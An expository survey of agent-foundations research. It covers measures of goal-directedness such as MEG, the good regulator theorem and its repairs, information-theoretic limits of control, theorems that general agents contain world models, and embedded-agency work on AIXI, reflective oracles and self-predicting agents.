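
*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the number of bits that a hypothesis about a system's goal saves in predicting its actions. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it. A computer can calculate MEG for small problems.

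A goal doesn't predict anything until we say how competently the system pursues it. For every achievable level of expected utility, MEG takes the policy with the highest entropy among those that reach that level. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. For a single decision, the resulting policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is 0 for random behaviour and grows with competence. The score of a policy ρ is

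MEG_U(ρ) = max over ρ* of E_ρ[ Σ (log ρ*(d) − log 1/n) ],

where ρ* ranges over these maximum-entropy policies, the sum runs over the decisions d, and n is the number of actions available for each.

In the group's main example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves one way. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction saves 0.28 bits compared with a random guess. The saving is 1 bit if the mouse always goes towards the cheese, and also 1 bit if it always avoids the cheese, because always avoiding it is equally unlikely to be an accident.

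MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG does not change when the utilities are rescaled, and that MEG is zero for a goal the system can't affect. They also proved that if a system can influence next week only through tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's events as towards next week's. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait for distant results to find evidence of a goal. If the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score across a class of utility functions.

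In the small 2024 experiments, an agent crossed a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares, trying to reach a goal without going over a cliff. For the best policy, MEG relative to the true reward fell from 37.8 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) with a goal of one square to 16.8 with three, because more policies do well when the goal is easier. With four squares it rose slightly, to 18.9. When a neural network searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. With a larger goal, the agent still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its path better than the true one.

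The search only gives a lower bound. For the one-square goal it found 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8.

Mistakes lowered the score sharply. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 relative to the true reward and 26.1 relative to the fitted one. This is probably because, under MEG's predictions, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, while these random moves were as common beside the cliff as anywhere else.

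### After 2024

MEG doesn't distinguish an agent that isn't trying from one that lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, replaced it for language models with a ratio:

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the agent's capabilities − random performance).

They estimated the denominator from subtasks. For example, they tested how accurately a model could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, then simulated how tall a two-block tower it should be able to build with that accuracy. If random choice gives an average height of 15 cm, the simulation predicts 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm, then the ratio is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because the models took too few measurements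 when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Telling the models to try harder helped only a little. The ratio separates effort from skill, but it isn't measured in bits, and it requires a known goal that divides into subtasks.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. Every policy gets a MEG of zero, so the measure can't distinguish a hungry mouse from one that is just wandering. If MEG measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say, this is not a serious fault, because the mouse's behaviour in that maze provides no evidence. Granularity is a more serious problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and the score depends on which variables the observer chooses, as MacDermott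 and colleagues had already acknowledged. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that react to each other, where the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Some researchers have started looking inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with a search for representations of the goal in the model's internal activity. It notes that behaviour can in principle reveal an agent's goal if, among other things, the agent is optimal and the observer can design its environments. These conditions are unlikely to hold for language models.

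### A ball, a thermostat and a fitted goal

Three cases show how much the measures differ in separating agents from other systems. The first is the ball that always rolls from one of 1,024 places to the bottom of a valley. In the second, a thermostat always keeps a room in the right one of 16 temperature bands, which would all be equally likely without it. In the third, someone watches 30 random coin flips and then declares that exact sequence to be the goal.

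| Measure | Ball | Thermostat | Fitted goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimisation power | 10 bits | 4 bits | 30 bits |
| Entropy reduction | 10 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits, if the flips stay random |
| Wentworth's saving in code length | depends on the unit of utility | depends on the unit of utility | as large as one likes |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | infinite | infinite | infinite |
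| Kosoy's measure | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| MEG | 1 bit per step | 1 bit per decision | up to the maximum |

Yudkowsky's measure gives the ball 10 bits only if the baseline leaves out the valley. If the baseline includes the valley and gravity, the ball was certain to reach the bottom, so it gets 0. MEG treats each move left or right as a decision. A preference for low ground predicts every move, so the ball gets the same score per step as a mouse that always finds the cheese. Kosoy's measure gives the ball almost nothing because "move downhill" is about as short as any description of the goal. By a similar rule in Yudkowsky's essay, there is no point in saying that a coin wants to land heads if it always does, since "it always lands heads" is a simpler description.

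The thermostat also follows a rule about as short as its goal, but its behaviour can change when someone turns the dial. If the dial moves between 18 and 22 degrees, no utility function of temperature alone predicts the heater well. MEG gives the full score only if the observer lets the goal depend on the dial setting. If the heater is broken and can't affect the room, MEG is zero. The number of bits a thermostat can remove also depends on how much its sensor reveals about the room.

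A goal can be fitted to an outcome after the fact. To guard against this, Yudkowsky requires that stating the goal and the optimiser's power shorten the description of everything observed, as in a two-part code. If the goal is a particular sequence of 30 coin flips, stating it takes about 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. Wentworth's equivalence has no such safeguard. A reader's discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a ball that settles in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. Utilities of 3.3, 2.3 and 0 for the large, medium and small holes reproduce these frequencies exactly, with a relative entropy of zero, but only because someone chose them to match.

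As a safeguard, MEG excludes the system's own actions from the variables its goal can depend on. This may not be enough when the states reveal the actions. Suppose a robot follows an arbitrary fixed path through a large grid and never comes near a square it has already visited. A utility function that assigns higher utility to each successive square on the path predicts every move and gives the robot the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, which would bring MEG closer to Kosoy's measure.

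## How much an agent must know about its surroundings

Measures such as MEG score a system by its behaviour. Another possible sign of an agent is information about its surroundings, which a system that reliably controls them presumably carries. Since 1970, researchers have tried to show through several theorems that good control requires a model of the thing being controlled, or at least a certain number of bits about it.

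### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result comes from the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They concluded that model-making had gone from optional to compulsory, and that the brain must form models of its environment in order to regulate it well. The proof uses five premises:

1. The system is in some state s, which has a fixed probability p(s).
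2. The regulator takes an action r with probability p(r|s), so its action can depend on the exact state.
3. The state and the action together determine an outcome z.
4. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible.
5. All optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. (This only shortens the proof.)

In any one state, all the actions an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the action with the more common outcome would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, which an optimal regulator already minimises. The regulator may as well always use the same action in a given state, so the simplest optimal regulator is a function h from states to actions. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

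But h can be almost any function. If a regulator's goal is to stop the flow in a pipe, and closing a valve does this at any pressure, then always closing the valve is optimal. The regulator's h maps every state to the same action, so the action carries 0 bits about the pressure, yet the regulator still counts as a model. Conant and Ashby considered many possible definitions of a model and admitted that one might seem able to prove almost anything by adjusting the definition. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that their definition is far too permissive because it covers systems that use no internal model.

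The second premise, that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, is also a problem because it assumes much of what a theorem about models ought to derive. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) is inspired by the theorem but describes its premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

### Memory for tasks not yet known

John Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His first step is to let the regulator see only an observation x, which may leave it unsure of the state s, and to measure success by expected utility. If two observations give the same probabilities P(s|x), the regulator faces the same decision after both and has no reason to act differently, so its action depends only on those probabilities. It therefore behaves like a regulator that calculates P(s|x) and then decides, even if it is only a lookup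 table from observations to actions.

To force the regulator to hold a model, Wentworth adds a memory. The regulator sees x, stores a value m, and loses access to x. A second input y then sets the task, and the regulator must act on m and y alone. Suppose the regulator acts optimally, its memory holds as little information as possible, and the tasks are varied enough that any two different distributions P(s|x) call for different actions in at least one task. Then m must correspond one-to-one with P(s|x). If two observations gave different distributions but the same m, the regulator would get some task wrong. Storing different values of m for the same distribution would use more information than necessary.

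For example, suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off, and x is three independent readings that are each right 80% of the time. There are eight possible sequences, but the probability that the switch is on depends only on whether zero, one, two or three readings say "on", and is about 1.5%, 20%, 80% or 98.5% respectively. If the task is to guess the switch's position, the memory needs only the majority reading, which takes 1 bit. Suppose instead that the task is to accept or refuse a ticket that pays $1 if the switch is on, at a price of 10, 50 or 90 cents. Each of the four probabilities leads to a different set of decisions across the three prices, so the memory must hold the count, which takes about 2 bits. Storing the full sequence would take about 2.8 bits, but the order of the readings doesn't affect any of the decisions.

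The theorem depends mostly on the variety of later tasks. The limit on memory matters too, because a regulator with unlimited storage could keep the raw readings and never combine them. Exact optimality is the least realistic condition, since a regulator that tolerates small losses can merge distributions that are nearly the same. The theorem limits memory but not computation. If x were the output of a secure pseudorandom generator and s its seed, an optimal regulator would have to recover the seed, which no efficient regulator could do.

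Even when all the conditions hold, "model" means only that different distributions get different labels, so the memory in the example could store the letters A to D. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extended the original result to regulators with imperfect knowledge and to outcomes that are partly random.

### One bit of control for one bit of observation

Neither version of the theorem gives the number of bits needed for a given amount of control. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) derives a bound by comparing controllers that observe a system with controllers that act blindly.

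Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's action. A blind controller's action is independent of X. An observing controller's action shares I(X;C) bits with X. Write B for the most entropy that any blind controller can remove, starting from any distribution over states. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C).

The proof that Touchette and Lloyd give in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* has four steps:

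1. Consider only the occasions when the observing controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions the state has the distribution p(x|c), and the controller does exactly what a blind controller would do if it always took action c from that starting distribution. So H(X|c) − H(X′|c) ≤ B.
2. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B.
3. Knowing the action can't raise the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
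4. Therefore H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B, and H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C).

In the simplest example, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so B = 0. A controller that sees the state and flips it only when it is 1 always leaves the system in state 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. If the controller's sensor is wrong 10% of the time, I(X;C) falls to 0.53 bits. The final state is then 0 with probability 0.9 and has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the controller removes 0.53 bits, which equals the limit.

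Information matters in this example because both actions are reversible. If a third action reset the system to 0, even a blind controller could remove the whole bit. In a chaotic system, the actions may instead add entropy. If every available action adds at least half a bit per step, a controller must take in at least half a bit of information per step just to keep the entropy from rising.

One bit of observation can make a difference of more than one bit when the blind controller faces the same starting distribution. The theorem's one-bit limit applies to the improvement over B, which allows the blind controller any starting distribution. Suppose a dial has 32 positions. If the controller names the dial's position correctly, the dial moves to 0. If not, it jumps at random to one of the other 31. Let the dial start at one of two known positions with equal probability, so that its entropy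 is 1 bit. A controller that sees which one it is brings the entropy down to 0. The best blind controller has to guess between them, is wrong half the time, and raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits, so the one bit of observation has made a difference of 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because B = 0, which a blind controller achieves when the dial starts in a known position, by naming that position and leaving the entropy at 0.

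Researchers in agent foundations use the inequality in reverse, to infer how much a system knows from how much entropy it removes. If it removes more than B, its actions must carry at least the difference in information about the initial state. This lower bound can be weak. Suppose a computer picks a random 5-bit string and a player enters another. If the two match, the computer's string changes to 00000, and otherwise it stays the same. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the fifth removes about 2.17 bits of entropy. B is 1 bit, because a blind player who always enters 11111 can remove 1 bit if the string is initially equally likely to be 00000 or 11111. The inequality therefore shows only that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually has 4.

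If expected utility replaces entropy, a bound of this form can't show that an agent knows anything about its surroundings. A blind controller that may start from any state could choose the one that allows the greatest gain and take the best action there, and no observer can improve on that. In 2026, researchers proved a related bound for how closely the outcomes match a goal distribution. It keeps the actual starting conditions in the baseline but adds an error term.

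All these bounds limit how much entropy an agent can remove with a given amount of information, but they don't guarantee that it removes that much. For example, a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each shares 5 bits of information with the computer's string but removes no entropy.

### What the computer's case knows

Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, asked how to tell, from physics alone, that knowledge is building up in some region of a closed system. This matters in practice because the owners of a vacuum-cleaning robot might want to switch it off if it had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. They would be less worried if it had only recorded data from which someone could in principle work out the psychology.

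An increase in mutual information is an obvious candidate for a definition of gaining knowledge. Suppose a computer with a camera sits in a shipping container and is programmed to find an object and record its location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the mutual information between the computer and the rest of the container rises, whatever format the computer uses. Resemblance, another definition that Flint rejected, doesn't cover this case, because a string of zeros and ones looks nothing like a container.

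But the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case. Each photon may knock an electron or a chemical bond out of place, so over time the case acquires a microscopic imprint that also depends on the object's position. Measured by mutual information, the case could know as much about the object as the computer does. A second counterexample is a computer that scans its own processor with an electron microscope and draws up a circuit diagram. It seems to be learning about itself, but the mutual information between an object and itself always equals the object's entropy, so learning doesn't increase it. Flint concluded that mutual information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because it ignores whether the information is accessible and useful.

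One reader replied that many other things disturb the case, and that the imprint would look scrambled to anyone who didn't know what they were, like a message combined with a random key. Mutual information therefore probably still works as a measure for most real containers, but the answer depends on what the observer already knows about the disturbances. The usable information of Xu and colleagues handles the problem more directly, since no feasible predictor could read the object's position from displaced electrons, but it also depends on the observer.

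### Ranking information by its uses

Flint next tried a definition based on usefulness, which David Blackwell had developed in the 1950s. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes a measurement by a table κ of the probabilities of each reading in each state of the world. One measurement, κ₁, is a garbling of another, κ₂, if someone who has only the reading from κ₂ can process it, perhaps adding randomness, to produce a reading with the probabilities of κ₁. For example, a height copied in bad handwriting is a garbling of the original figure. In matrix form, κ₁ = λκ₂, where λ is the table that describes the processing.

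Blackwell's theorem states that κ₁ is a garbling of κ₂ if and only if κ₂ allows at least as high an expected utility as κ₁ in every decision problem. The forward direction is easy to prove, because anyone with κ₂ can garble its output and then act as a user of κ₁ would. The converse is much harder. Given two tables, a computer can search for λ efficiently, but tiny rounding errors can change whether it finds one.

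The order captures something that mutual information misses. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the world is in state 0, 1 or 2, and two measurements, X₁ and X₂, each read 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

| Reading | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| X₂ = 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| X₂ = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

X₂ carries 0.66 bits about the state and X₁ only 0.31, but X₁ is more useful to a player who must bet on state 1 or state 2 and wins $1 if right. With X₁, the player bets on state 1 after a reading of 0 and on state 2 after a reading of 1, and wins half the time. With X₂, the best strategy wins only three times in eight, because much of the information X₂ carries is about state 0, where neither bet wins.

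Rauh and colleagues found this paradoxical for a further reason. The two measurements detect state 2 equally well, and X₁ carries no other information about the state, yet using X₁ still gives a higher payoff in the game. A reader of Flint's account pointed out that the paradox comes from mixing two sets of tasks. X₂ is at least as good as X₁ whenever the payoff depends only on whether the world is in state 2, but in this game the payoff also differs between states 0 and 1.

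The Blackwell order has worse problems as a definition of knowledge. It can't rank most pairs of measurements, because each is better for some task. Like mutual information, it also ignores how much processing is needed to use the information. If the imprint on the computer's case determines the object's position, then the computer's record is a garbling of the imprint, and the case ranks at least as high as the computer. Allowing every possible goal doesn't help, because any fact is useful for some goal. Flint judged that the order helps only a little and still doesn't show whether the robot understands psychology or merely records data.

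### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a proof that agents able to pursue many different goals need an internal model of the world. They ask whether someone who knows only an agent's policy could work out how its environment behaves, rather than asking how much information the agent holds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

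The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent has at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a robot's goal might be either to repair a machine by following a set procedure or to find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of up to n steps, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

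Richens and colleagues proved that the policy then determines an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and watch which option it pursues. For example, one option might require a transition to happen at most k times in 100 tries, and the other more than k times. If the transition's probability P is 0.3, a good agent will choose the second option when k is well below 30 and the first when k is well above it, so P can be estimated from the value of k at which the agent switches.

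Under this bound, if an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of up to 501 steps, its policy still determines a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. The bound allows proportionally larger errors for rare events. If an agent has a failure rate of 10% on the same goals, the error bound for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.002, twice the probability itself, so the agent needn't know much about such events. The group also proved that nothing useful about these probabilities can be inferred from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it pursues them perfectly.

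In experiments, Richens and colleagues measured the greatest goal depth, n, at which an agent's average regret stayed within 4%. As n grew, the average error of the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method also recovered accurate models from agents that badly violated the theorem's assumption about competence.

One objection to the theorem is that real agents rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't, to agents that act partly at random, and to less general agents. The requirement that the agent accept a wide range of artificial goals is harder to avoid, and because of it the theorem doesn't cover a chess program that only ever tries to win, however well it plays.

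Richens and colleagues prove that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning the model. The policy "contains" the model in the same sense that the rules of chess contain the best move in every position. An outsider has to question the agent many times and do a calculation to obtain the probabilities, and the agent itself may never do anything similar.

### Where the model is

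Each of these results assumes that someone has already decided which variables are the system's state, which are the agent's actions and, in Wentworth's version, which are the agent's memory. The results therefore don't show how to find a model inside a given physical system. Deciding which parts of a system are the agent and which are its world is a separate and difficult problem.

If a thermostat keeps a room in one of 16 temperature bands, and no blind heater could remove any entropy, Touchette and Lloyd's bound implies that the thermostat's actions must carry at least 4 bits of information about what the temperature would otherwise have been. Something in the device must therefore vary with the room's temperature. Both the sensor and the plastic casing do. The bound leaves open how to tell them apart, which requires knowing how the device works.

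Richens and colleagues' method has a similar limit because it uses only the policy. A network that simulates its environment and an enormous lookup table with the same policy would yield the same recovered model. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and is applied to systems ranging from video generators to learned simulators.

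Measuring mutual information also takes many runs, as in Flint's container example, but a particular robot has only one history. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) instead models the world and the regulator as two deterministic Turing machines that exchange symbols over shared tapes. This suits a single pair of systems better, but it assumes from the start that the two machines are separate.

Wentworth's theorem is probably the most useful guide for examining the inside of a real system, because it shows where to look. If everything an agent retains from its past must pass through a narrow channel, and the agent does nearly as well as possible on many unpredictable tasks, then the channel's contents should track the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign. An investigator who has found such a channel can test this, but the theorem doesn't explain how to find one.

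## Universal prediction by an agent inside its world

The theorems about control and world models assume a predefined boundary between agent and world, as does AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 by combining the universal prior with planning. Much of the work on embedded agents starts from AIXI and tries to make it part of the world it acts in.

### The agent outside the world

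At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. An environment ν is a program that reads the actions so far and gives probabilities for the next percept. AIXI combines all such environments into one mixture,

ξ(e₁…e_t | a₁…a_t) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…e_t | a₁…a_t), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ, assuming that it will go on choosing in the same way.

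For example, suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, and one is 2 bits longer, so the shorter has a probability of 80% and the longer 20%. Both predict that the left button pays $1. The shorter program predicts that the right button pays nothing, and the longer one predicts $3. With one press remaining, AIXI presses left, because right is worth only 60 cents on average. With ten presses remaining, always pressing left earns $10. Trying right first and then using the better button earns an expected $13.20, so AIXI experiments.

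By construction, AIXI maximizes expected reward under ξ, but it doesn't eventually do well in every environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 proof that every deterministic agent, including AIXI, has environments in which it keeps falling short of the best achievable value by nearly a quarter of the possible range.

AIXI's optimality assumes that it has more computing power than any environment it considers. It also assumes that AIXI interacts with the world only by receiving percepts and taking actions, so nothing in the environment can slow it down, erase its memory or change how it chooses.

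### What breaks when the agent is embedded

Limiting AIXI's computing power would make it computable, but it still couldn't exist in any world it considers. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a predictor that considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per turn. Running them all takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so any program that simulates a world containing the predictor must also take more than t steps, and the predictor gives that world probability zero.

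AIXI also treats its actions as uncaused. Its hypotheses take those actions as inputs and don't explain them, so AIXI can't learn anything about a copy of itself from its own choice. If the agent and the world form one deterministic process, it isn't clear what "would happen" if the agent did something that its program will not do.

Soares illustrates the problem of hardware with a game. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent can open the box and take all ten by reversing a hash, which takes a great deal of computation. But the box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes. The reward depends on how the agent computes as well as on what it does, and no environment in Hutter's framework can represent that.

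Orseau and Ring point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of its environment. AIXI, by contrast, assumes a perfect record of its past. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or processor.

AIXI could learn to avoid anvils, because some of its programs predict that all reward stops after an anvil falls on a certain processor. However, in every hypothesis AIXI keeps choosing actions with its full abilities after the anvil lands, so it can't represent damage that would make it choose badly.

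### What has been proved

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried to turn these informal worries into theorems. They studied the most direct repair, which applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so that a single program has to predict both. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. An agent that plans with the resulting predictor is called joint AIXI. Its own actions count as evidence about the world, because programs that predicted those actions well gain weight.

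In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, each percept is one bit that repeats the action just taken. They proved that for some action sequences, the probability joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the correct percept does not converge to 1. The product of these probabilities over time goes to 0, so the total log loss is infinite. AIXI's ordinary mixture contains a short program that copies the action, and the product never falls below that program's weight, so its total log loss is finite.

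The harmful action sequences are uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions because joint AIXI's choices, like AIXI's, come from a process that is not among its hypotheses. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so whether it fails remains an open question.

A small correction solves part of the problem by rescaling each prediction so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to 1, leaving no probability for programs that stop producing output. The corrected predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, but that question is also open.

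The proved failure therefore concerns one predictor facing hostile actions. No one has yet proved that AIXI would mishandle damage to its hardware. The claim that it would rests on arguments like Soares's game. These are persuasive about what the framework leaves out, but they don't establish how an agent built on it would behave.

### Letting the world run the agent

Orseau and Ring made the most radical change, in two stages. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. A computer outside the environment, with no resource limits, still runs that program. Even so, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for each agent there is an environment that uses the agent's code to identify it, gives it no reward and gives every other agent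 the maximum reward.

In the second stage, the environment also runs the program, and the separate actions and percepts disappear. What remains is a choice of the initial program π₁, with a length limit of l bits. The best π₁ is the one that maximises

E_ρ[ Σ γ_t u(π₁…π_t) ],

where ρ gives the probabilities of how the world will develop with π₁ in it, π_t is the state of the agent's part of the world at time t, u scores the history so far, and γ_t is the weight given to time t.

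In Orseau and Ring's example, the agent starts as a square of cells in a cellular automaton. The utility is 1 for each step on which a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart, so the best initial square may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them. The programmers make the only real choice when they set the initial cells.

This definition avoids self-reference by ranking programs by their results, whether or not they model themselves. But it doesn't explain how a good embedded agent reasons. Soares objects that it also requires ρ, a distribution that already contains our beliefs about the world, so it explains little about how an agent should learn. If ρ is the universal prior, no program can compute the expected values, although the best π₁ is a finite string.

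### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

A different repair keeps AIXI's way of reasoning and enlarges its set of hypotheses to include AIXI itself. The obstacle is a contradiction that arises when agents predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, the loser always has a reason to choose differently.

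*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness to avoid the contradiction. Its oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

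A machine can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This makes any fixed answer wrong, and the same trick shows that no program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. The proof that one oracle can satisfy all such requirements at once uses a fixed-point theorem, much like the proof that logical induction has stable prices.

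In Matching Pennies, the first player should choose heads if the second is more likely to choose heads, and the second should choose heads if the first is more likely to choose tails. Each player asks the oracle which side the other is more likely to choose. If either player's choice were certain, the oracle's answers would lead to a contradiction, so the only consistent answers make both players choose heads with probability 1/2. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

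AIXI can also use a reflective oracle. If its hypotheses are machines with access to the oracle, AIXI becomes such a machine too, so the true world can contain AIXI and still be one of its hypotheses. The agent then gives the real situation a positive prior probability, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, and its predictions converge to the truth.

No program can answer every question that a reflective oracle can. But some of these oracles are limit-computable, so a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities, although in general nobody can tell how close a guess is. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI. The oracle doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because if a machine might never halt, the oracle can assign the probability of not halting to either output.

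In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) used this construction to solve Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 problem of finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Players can learn to play nearly best responses in any computable game, even if they begin without knowing the game or that other players exist. They repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follow the best plan for it for a while.

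Wyeth and colleagues' result depends heavily on the oracle. A rational player of Matching Pennies randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected values. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that slight random changes to the payoffs destroy such ties, and the players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this failure partly because their games come from a countable list, which excludes arbitrary changes. The oracle can also distribute the missing probability from non-halting machines so that the two values are exactly equal.

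They also doubt the assumption that all players share one oracle, and say it is hard to justify for people. It seems more natural for an agent that is only predicting itself, or perhaps for the parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead. For each possible next action, it uses a model of itself to predict what it would do afterwards, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. As the self-model learns from these improved choices, this one-step search amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

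The original argument that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance assumed that the agent's self-model could represent the agent's actual policy, but it didn't construct a class of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed such a class using a reflective oracle. The original argument also needed a condition that limits how much the self-model can fall behind the best possible policy after an unusual action.

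Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, showed that mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior violate the condition. Kim and Lee then proved that Self-AIXI comes close to optimal in the long run without this condition, provided there is a grain of truth.

Kim and Lee also introduced AIQI, a universal agent that has no model of its environment. For each action, it predicts the total reward over a fixed number of future steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but occasionally acts at random, so the 2011 limit on deterministic agents doesn't apply to it. With suitable settings, it comes as close as desired to the best achievable value. This result again requires a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can supply, so the ideal agent is no more computable than the others. Kim and Lee ran experiments with a computable approximation.

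Meulemans and colleagues extended self-prediction to worlds with many agents. In their framework, each hypothesis is a program that describes a whole universe and generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An agent's choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose two copies of an agent play a game in which each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. If the agent thinks its copy will match its action with probability q, it expects 3q dollars from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, about 71%. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would defect, because they consider only what their own choice causes and so treat the other player's action as fixed. Philosophers still dispute which kind of reasoning is rational.

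Meulemans and colleagues proved that the Solomonoff prior always gives positive mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment, because similar agents compress well together. A universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent takes about 1,000 fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents of that length. The prior therefore gives the universe with two copies about 2^1000 times the weight of any particular universe with two such unrelated agents.

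A grain of truth can come from either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a mixture of universes whose programs can query the mixture's own predictions. It provably exists but is uncomputable, since no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. Unlike a reflective oracle, it discards the probability of non-halting programs, which is closer to what Solomonoff intended. However, all agents must share the same prior, and each can consult the inductor only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only approximately.

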